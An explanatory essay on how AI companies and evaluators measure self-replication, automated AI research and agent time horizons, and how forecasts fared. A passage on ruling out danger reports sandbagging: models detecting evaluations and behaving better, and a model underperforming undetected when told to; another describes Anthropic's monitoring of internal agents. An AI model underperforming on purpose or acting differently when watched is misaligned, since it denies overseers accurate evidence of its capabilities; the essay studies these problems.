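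OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists replication as a "research category", an ability the company studies but does not yet track for every major release. Its definition is also much narrower, requiring the AI to commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that quietly earned enough to pay for a growing number of servers could meet the 2023 definition without coming close to OpenAI's.

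Both companies therefore gave replication less weight while models were getting better at it. They have a reasonable argument, since copying alone harms nobody and the danger depends on what the copies can do. But the original reason for the threshold still applies. Once a model can spread on its own, testers will find it much harder to put a limit on what it can do.

### Automating AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, when it downgraded self-replication. It worries that AI could speed up its own development so much that all the other dangers would arrive quickly. Anthropic's threshold now has two conditions, and meeting either one crosses it. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical.

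| Threshold | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: replacement | models could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five) |
| Anthropic: "dramatic acceleration" | AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and further acceleration seems likely |
| OpenAI: High | the model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
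| OpenAI: Critical | a superhuman research agent exists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar pair of levels. One was for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates, and the other was for AI that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a comparable cost.

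Anthropic defines twice the rate as two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally make training nine times more effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times more effective. The baseline is the fastest progress over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speedup, so a company whose rate of progress tripled because of AI could meet Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's.

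Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers also need computers for their experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally. In that model, making discoveries twice as fast on the same computers takes four times as much labour.

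The threshold also excludes speedups that only offset a slowdown. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI but stays steady with it, AI has doubled the rate. Anthropic would not count this, because it wants to detect the start of self-improvement that keeps getting faster. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI tests for its High level with tasks from AI research. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models try to fix 41 real bugs from the company's experiments, each of which had taken its researchers hours or days. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, the equivalent of fixing 32 bugs, which was below OpenAI's indicator for High capability. A model that fixes 78% of such bugs on average could easily score anywhere from 65% to 90% on a set of only 41, so OpenAI sensibly uses other tests as well. By November, OpenAI had decided that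 GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach the High level, according to an announcement quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has crossed the line. Outside organisations tested both GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.5, for the other tracked dangers but not for self-improvement. OpenAI's announcement in November shows that it is willing to report crossing a threshold, but outsiders still can't easily check whether the report came on time.

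### Ruling a danger out and showing that it exists

To rule out a danger, testers need tasks that any dangerous model would pass, so that failure is strong evidence against the danger. Harmless models may pass some of these tasks too. METR's 2023 tasks were of this kind, and passing them would have proved little because they were easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). To show that the danger exists, testers need tasks much closer to the dangerous activity itself, which only a dangerous model could pass.

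Suppose testers estimate that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model passes their test 99% of the time if it tries. The table shows how the test result should change their estimate.

| Situation | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of harmless models pass | 0.2% | 22% |
| 95% of harmless models pass | 2% | 10% |
| 40% of harmless models pass, and dangerous models fail on purpose half the time | 9% | 12% |

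In the first case, failing the test almost rules out the danger, but passing it still leaves the danger unlikely. In the second, the test has become too easy, so nearly every model passes and a pass leaves the estimate at about 10%. In the third, even failing the test provides little reassurance.

OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, then concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. Astra had a perfect score on one hacking benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the software flaws used in the test during training. So it also had Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, while experts supervised but gave no ideas.

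Astra succeeded on both. The experts then found that the browser version lacked some of the usual protections, so OpenAI repeated the test on the official release, and Astra succeeded again. The outside lab Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. This suggests that the ability is unreliable, but it doesn't invalidate Astra's successes.

### Why ruling out gets harder

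As models improve, they start to pass the easy tests and testers have to use harder ones. Failing a hard test leaves a smaller margin of safety than failing an easy one. OpenAI, for example, has replaced an older test of self-improvement that was becoming saturated. AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026).

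A failing result also applies only to the agent tested. Someone may build a better scaffold for the same model after its developer has ruled out the danger and released it. AISI described its hacking results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Models may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR reports that models can usually detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being caught when OpenAI told it to. The AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no model that wrote about underperforming deliberately, though a few models detected the test and acted differently. The search could have missed a model that underperformed deliberately without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

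In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on fixed tests and began to require a written case that a model is far enough from each threshold. Such a case can draw on more kinds of evidence than a test score, but it is harder for outsiders to check. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic used to promise to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with more flexible responses.

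The "dramatic acceleration" threshold depends less on any single test because it concerns a company's progress over months. But it may give little warning, since the acceleration can only be observed after it begins. The company must also work out how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from extra staff or computers. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the company had already met it.

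## What records from real workplaces show

Most of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies doing that research. In 2026 they began to publish records of what their staff asked agents to do and how it turned out. These records cover jobs that someone needed done, so there is no question of whether the tasks resemble real work. But staff choose which jobs to give agents, and they choose differently as the agents improve, so the success rate depends on those choices as well as on the agents.

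### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI was the first to publish, in September, with *Research acceleration* (2026). The company graded its researchers' sessions with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts other agents' work into categories. The method needs two judgements about each session: whether the agent did what the researcher asked, and how long a person would have taken. OpenAI groups the tasks into bands by estimated time, such as four to eight hours, and calculates a success rate for each band. It counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

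OpenAI leaves sessions with an uncertain outcome out of its success rate. Suppose the classifier labels 40 of 100 sessions as successes and 47 as failures, and can't classify the other 13. The published rate would be 40 out of 87, or 46%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 53%. The classifier can also label bad work as a success. TechRadar notes that assignments that look complete sometimes contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

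The human times are rougher than METR's because nobody does the task for comparison. Even if the classifier estimates as well as METR's experts, it could easily be wrong by a factor of four. Such errors put some short jobs in the four-to-eight-hour band and raise its success rate, so long tasks probably look easier for agents than they are.

### The rise from March to October

In November the company published a second report with the same main title. According to Naam, it has a longer series and an updated method, so joining its numbers to September's would be a mistake. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

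| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between March and October, the odds of success nearly tripled in the shorter band and rose by a factor of 3.6 in the longer one, so agents improved somewhat more on longer tasks. Moving up a band, which doubles the task length, halved the odds in March and cut them by 37% in October. The October drop is close to the one-third drop per doubling on METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5.

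Success varies far more with the kind of work than with its length. The table combines rates from OpenAI's overview with two from a Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
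| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The top two mostly involve reading something and reporting on it, while the bottom two involve building software that has to work with other software. Human time may also be a poor guide to how hard monitoring is. A person who watches a training run for four hours probably spends much of that time waiting, so a four-hour monitoring task may require very little thought.

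### The choice of tasks

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, suppose that agents do only two kinds of work, monitoring at 79% success and inference code (the software that runs finished models) at 25%. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. That is nearly as big as the rise in the two-to-four-hour band.

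The real shift was surely less extreme, but some of it went in this direction. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable growth in researchers' use of agents for technical help and for monitoring, where agents later had their highest success rates. Researchers also began to delegate higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this lowering effect, but tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty.

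Economists have a similar problem when they measure inflation, because people buy different things from year to year, so they price a fixed basket of goods. OpenAI could similarly calculate a success rate for each kind of work every month and average the rates with fixed weights. This would correct for a move from coding to monitoring, but not for researchers who learn which coding jobs an agent can handle and do the rest themselves.

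Some of the September evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. Researchers had no reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless they were getting it elsewhere, so this is decent evidence that agents answer such questions.

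The number of experiments per person also reached a record in August, but this is harder to interpret because OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot.

### How often people step in

An agent can succeed at a task with human help. In the six months covered by the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows for human direction, an agent that needs a correction every afternoon could still meet it, although it would fail any test that required it to work without help.

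The number of interventions is an imperfect measure of how much help an agent needs. A researcher may interrupt to correct a mistake, or because they have thought of something else they want. They may also miss a mistake because they aren't watching. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Nobody can follow 16 agents closely, so as people run more agents, interventions per task could fall even if the agents make as many mistakes as before.

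Running time has grown much faster than success. In May, agents ran for half a workday per researcher per day, counting eight hours of continuous running as a workday. By October, they ran for 5.7 workdays. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 a month earlier, and for the top tenth of users it was at least $23,000. Running time and dollar value both measure input, so an agent that runs all night without making progress raises them as much as one that fixes the bug.

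People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers credited humans with every central idea they named in GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of their ideas.

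These are recollections, and people can forget who thought of what in a long conversation. But they fit the usage data, in which high-level planning was a minimal share of the text agents produced.

### Google's and Anthropic's records

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model. By Naam's reading, agents inside Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. His equivalent figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, which he adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks set by researchers and for faults in the agents' tools. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving.

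Naam's adjustment excludes impossible requests, as a benchmark would, which makes sense for measuring the model's ability. An employer who wants to know how often requests lead to finished work should leave them in, because staff will go on making unclear requests. Either way, the two companies' figures are surprisingly close, with agents failing at about one in five fairly small jobs.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development work in which AI has the main role. Its R&D Automation Index grades each area of work from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with AI working fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the measured work by August, up from less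 than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 for any of it.

The jump from under 1% to 26% probably makes progress look more sudden than it was. If many areas were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have raised them all to that level at about the same time. An index that gave partial credit for lower levels would have risen more smoothly. Anthropic also acknowledges a risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that risk applies to OpenAI's classifier too.

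Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, looked at permission rather than success. It found that experienced users were about twice as likely as new ones to let the agent run without approving each step. People at Anthropic could hardly approve each step, because about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. Software checks the agents' actions before they happen. Out of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A separate system reviews the records afterwards and passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

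Agents at Anthropic thus have a great deal of autonomy, in the sense that they can act without a person's approval. This is weak evidence of how capable they are, since the company may trust its monitoring software to catch the worst mistakes.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One weakness of company reports is that the company decides what to measure and publish. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

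METR saw benchmark results for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, spending on agents, counts of code changes, and internal staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases because it was too sensitive.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

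METR's own range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval allows only for noise in the scores under one method of analysis, and other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

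Unreleased models also affect the estimates. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it could include newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. thezvi concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule this out, but outsiders can't test them.

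METR gives two more reasons the figure may be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). The index is based on tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the "acceleration" is a return to normal.

OpenAI's own index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about a sixth higher, and the two indexes use different benchmarks, so the difference is poor evidence of acceleration. It doesn't rule out acceleration either, because most of the period came before the big rise in agent use at OpenAI, and a recent speedup would barely affect the average.

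### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR guesses that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from using AI in research. Anthropic's rate of model improvement rose from 1 to 1.9, so if METR means 80% of the added speed, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that rate by about 1.6. If AI accounted for only half of the added speed, the multiplier would be about 1.3.

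Part of the case rests on ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that staff mostly use AI as an assistant and that AI makes few fully autonomous contributions, although it saw signs that these will soon matter more. But other causes remain, and METR thinks they played a large part in late 2025. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This finding doesn't directly contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff, data and small experiments without its training compute growing faster. But it makes the 80% figure look like the least secure number in the assessment.

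Readers can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had written about 100 pages, and under the agreement Anthropic could redact anything in them that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In a statement quoted by Boston 25 News, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

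His argument is reasonable if the speedup is as dangerous as METR fears. But the public can see only the index and some survey results, and has to trust METR about the rest. METR itself is unsure how to interpret much of what it saw, because the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News. This suggests that AI companies don't always exaggerate their progress. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval, with redactions limited to matters such as customer data and details of model design. This arrangement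 is separate from the November assessment, and later reports under it may be easier to check.

### A trial with experienced developers

Usage records show how people worked with AI, but they have no control group, so they don't show how long the same people would have taken without it. METR ran a randomised controlled trial in the spring of 2025 to find out.

Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the procedure. METR recruited 16 developers from major open-source software projects. Each chose jobs from their own to-do list and split the large ones into pieces of an hour or two, which gave 246 tasks. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use any AI tools for that task or none. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

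The developers' early estimates let METR correct for differences in task size. If a developer expected one task to take an hour and another to take three, METR could compare each actual time with the estimate for that task. The developers made these estimates before they knew whether they could use AI, so they couldn't skew them in AI's favour.

The trial's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, gives the results:

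| Source | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before starting | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken developers 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it. They estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, which implies that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it, 30 minutes longer than it did.

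METR looked at 20 features of the trial that could have caused the slowdown, such as the size of the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools. It could not completely rule out that the experiment itself contributed, but the slowdown persisted across its analyses. The developers knew when they were using AI, which could have affected how they worked. No trial of this kind can avoid that, because developers can't be given a placebo in place of a coding assistant.

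The bigger limitation is that the trial covered a narrow set of developers and models. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, so they had less to gain than a newcomer from a tool that can explain unfamiliar code. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The trial is good evidence about experts using early-2025 models on familiar code, but very weak evidence about anyone using late-2026 agents.

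### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR ran a follow-up, and its Progress Report for December 2025 to February 2026 explains why the design no longer works well. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

This hides the effect the trial is meant to measure. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of those five tasks from the study, only one of the remaining six benefits from AI, and the measured saving falls to about 8%.

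Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time per task stopped being a good measure of productivity. For example, if a developer runs agents on three jobs at the same time, each job might take two hours instead of the hour and a half it would take without AI. Each job takes a third longer, but the developer finishes all three in two hours instead of four and a half, which is more than twice as fast.

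METR concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than its raw data suggested. The 2025 result was therefore out of date within a year, but the newer study could not give a reliable estimate of the speedup.

A trial could assign whole teams to work with or without AI for a month, which would account for agents running in parallel. But it would need many teams, and few would agree to a month without AI. METR has also explored estimating time savings automatically from the records of agents' sessions. This needs no volunteers, but it requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, which is also the weakness of OpenAI's classifier.

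### What staff believe about their own productivity

The largest productivity estimates come from workers' own reports. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

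Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company. METR (2026) had made similar objections in May to a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about productivity.

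Developers in the trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, which gives some idea of the possible error. The same correction would reduce Anthropic's twelvefold gain to eightfold, still far above the doubling that METR found for the company.

Bottlenecks could explain most of the remaining gap. Suppose a research project takes 24 days, with 12 spent on coding and analysis and 12 spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, they take one day, but the experiments still take 12. The project then takes 13 days, which is only 1.85 times as fast. The staff could therefore be right about their own work even if the company's progress only doubles. The example doesn't show that they are right, since a much smaller personal gain combined with shorter waits would give the same result.

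Measuring productivity by counting output instead of asking people can also be misleading. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the leading coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. This kind of question is better because people have to weigh AI against something whose value they know.

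The answers also imply a much smaller gain than twelvefold. If a team of ten gives up four people, the other six must be about 1.7 times as productive for the team to break even. Staff who believed that agents made them 12 times as productive should have been willing to give up far more colleagues. However, the two surveys covered different companies, and OpenAI's staff may have assumed they would fall back on older agents rather than work with none.

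In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer combined with a model from 2024. The question closely resembles OpenAI's definition of High capability in AI self-improvement, but the researchers did not have to test their preference by working with the engineer for a month.

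## Forecasts made from these measures

Company records also give forecasters a way to check their projections of autonomous work. Most of those projections extend METR's time horizon, which has grown steadily for years and has a unit that people outside the field can understand. A forecaster needs only a starting horizon, h₀, and a doubling time, d. After t months the horizon is:

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

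### One year ahead

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. A horizon of that length would grow to about 16 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, METR's original estimate, and to about 49 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Faisal reports that METR's November 2026 update put the best public models at about a working week, or roughly 40 hours.

The second result looks like a good forecast, but it isn't one. Kinniment and colleagues fitted the 3.6 months to data that included the models of 2026, so the formula was bound to come close. A fair test uses only doubling times that METR had published by January 2026:

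| Doubling time | Models behind the estimate | Horizon predicted for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 16 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 33 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 83 hours |

Together, the three estimates ranged from two working days to two working weeks. The middle one came closest, but in January nobody had a strong reason to prefer it.

An error in the starting horizon affects a predicted date less than a predicted length. On METR's revised tasks, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from just under three hours to just over 12. With a 3.6-month doubling time, those limits grow to 29 and 122 hours after a year. But the dates at which they reach 40 hours are less than eight months apart, because each factor of two in the starting horizon shifts the date by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead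 the forecast goes. The forecasts based on seven-month and 3.6-month doubling times differ by a factor of three after one year and more than nine after two.

### Forecasts that have come due

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress in 2025 that he had found reasonably compelling. They implied a time horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. AI companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed larger training runs, as the arguments assumed, but no very large jump followed. Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark six months after GPT-5.

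AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a projection in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. When tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*, a reader replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of that year. At the end of the year, Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Another reader pointed out that the scenario called for 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best models scored about 75%.

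METR's software may explain part of the ninefold miss on the horizon, because at the time it made 80% horizons too short. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* shows Claude Mythos with a four-hour horizon in early 2026, only months behind the forecast curve. But because that curve keeps getting steeper, even a short delay soon becomes a large gap in task length. According to Naam, the scenario had AI finishing tasks several months long by November 2026 and tasks more than a year long by the end of 2027.

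Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026. Her median for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she added a little because recent growth might have been faster. The November result was at about her 80th percentile, higher than she expected but not a great surprise.

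By 5 March Cotra, who had by then joined METR, thought the forecast much too low. Opus 4.6 had come out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR's set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. She guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

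Six weeks before the date Cotra gave for a 100-hour horizon, METR's estimate was 40 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI had warned in the spring that the recent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, because the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally either, but the tasks and projects that persuaded her were also few. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, so at METR's latest rate the horizon would reach 100 hours in mid-April 2027, about three and a half months after her date.

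Other forecasters that winter used METR's revised tasks to argue that horizons were growing tenfold a year. The revised data gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, which means horizons grew by a factor of 10.8 a year (2^(12/3.5)), compared with 3.3 on the original trend. The forecasters also predicted that this pace would not last. They attributed much of the extra speed to companies moving computing power into reinforcement learning, and argued that companies could not keep multiplying its share once it made up a large part of their spending. They expected growth to start slowing in 2026 and return to the old rate in 2027. Two years of fast growth would still have put horizons about two years ahead of the original trend.

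Horizons grew about eightfold from Opus 4.5 to the best models of November 2026, so the fast rate had mostly held and the predicted slowdown had not happened.

Counting each miss in doublings makes these forecasts comparable:

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast case | 8 hours, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.8 doublings too high |
| AI 2027, at 80% success | 4 hours, end of 2025 | 27 minutes | 3.2 too high |
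| Cotra, January | 24 hours, end of 2026 | about 40 hours by November | 0.7 too low |
| Cotra, March | over 100 hours, end of 2026 | about 40 hours by November | at least 1.3 too high |
| Tenfold a year | 48 hours, November 2026 | about 40 hours | 0.3 too high |

The forecasts that stayed close to a published trend were more accurate than the forecasts of a break from it. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the proponents of the most accurate trend line expected it to fail.

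All five also predict later points on METR's chart from earlier ones. Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 show how little a trend in software tasks reveals about other kinds of work. She thought AI could probably organise a birthday party for 20 guests but not a wedding for 100, and probably could not write a mathematics paper fit for a top journal. She was wrong about mathematics. By the autumn, OpenAI's models had begun to solve open problems in quick succession.

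### Long tasks made of short ones

Cotra's March post also questions whether anyone can extend the trend much further. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the last, but they can divide up a month-long project. One person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory system, provided someone has written down how the parts fit together.

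If that division worked perfectly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some planning and assigning the work and others doing it. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. Cotra doubts that it would work so well, because people on a team benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that a list of tickets can't capture. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than human teams do.

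One of her colleagues at METR suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large human team would need to do it. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, a team is hardly faster than one person, so the two measures give similar results. For longer tasks, they may diverge quickly. AI could therefore reach a 1,000-hour horizon much sooner than the old trend implies, but this would be a smaller advance than it appears.

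### From index points to hours

Forecasters often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate the horizon of a model that METR hasn't tested. Naam notes that among the models on METR's chart, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A model ten points ahead of another should therefore have about four times its horizon.

The conversion gives sensible growth rates. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and the 16.4 points a year that OpenAI found with its own version implies one every 3.7 months, close to METR's figure. Naam also reproduces a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's internal index to put the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours.

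Individual models fit less well. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.3 Codex spans six ECI points, equivalent to a factor of 2.3 in the time horizon. METR's estimate for Mythos alarmed some commentators in May, but Marcus pointed to an earlier graph by Naam that showed the model not far off the ECI trend. *General capability* observes that if hours measured capability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it. Steps between successive models look small on ECI. Converting between the two scales assumes that the relationship found in older models still holds for much stronger ones.

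### Naam's comparison

Naam used the conversion to test forecasts against company records. He estimated an 80% horizon from ECI scores and compared it with the task length at which agents inside each company succeed 80% of the time. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear requests and faulty tools.

| Company | 80% horizon in company records | Gap | Horizon implied by ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
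| OpenAI | 16 minutes (adjusted) | 33 times | about 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 times | about 6 hours |

He puts the original AI 2027 projection more than 100 times too high by the same standard.

Noise in the index can't explain gaps this large. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which is almost two years of progress at Epoch AI's rate. The choice of an 80% success rate doesn't explain most of the gap either. A logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's October success rates in the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour bands crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, and METR's 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours is 18 times as long.

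### What could produce the gap

Some of the gap comes from differences in who was timed. METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own researchers may be up to ten times as fast. If they were ten times as fast on tasks of every length, OpenAI's gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about three. If newcomers instead lost a fixed hour and a half learning the code, the gap would remain close to 30. METR's small comparison of contractors and maintainers isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

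Unclear requests have a large effect at 80% success. If one request in ten is impossible, or too vague for anyone to satisfy, an agent must succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, that cuts its 80% horizon to about a third. If one request in five were like this, even a perfect agent could succeed at no more than 80%. Naam's 33-fold gap already includes a correction for such requests, and he finds that uncertainty about the correction doesn't change his overall conclusions. But changing the correction by a few percentage points could change the 16-minute figure a great deal.

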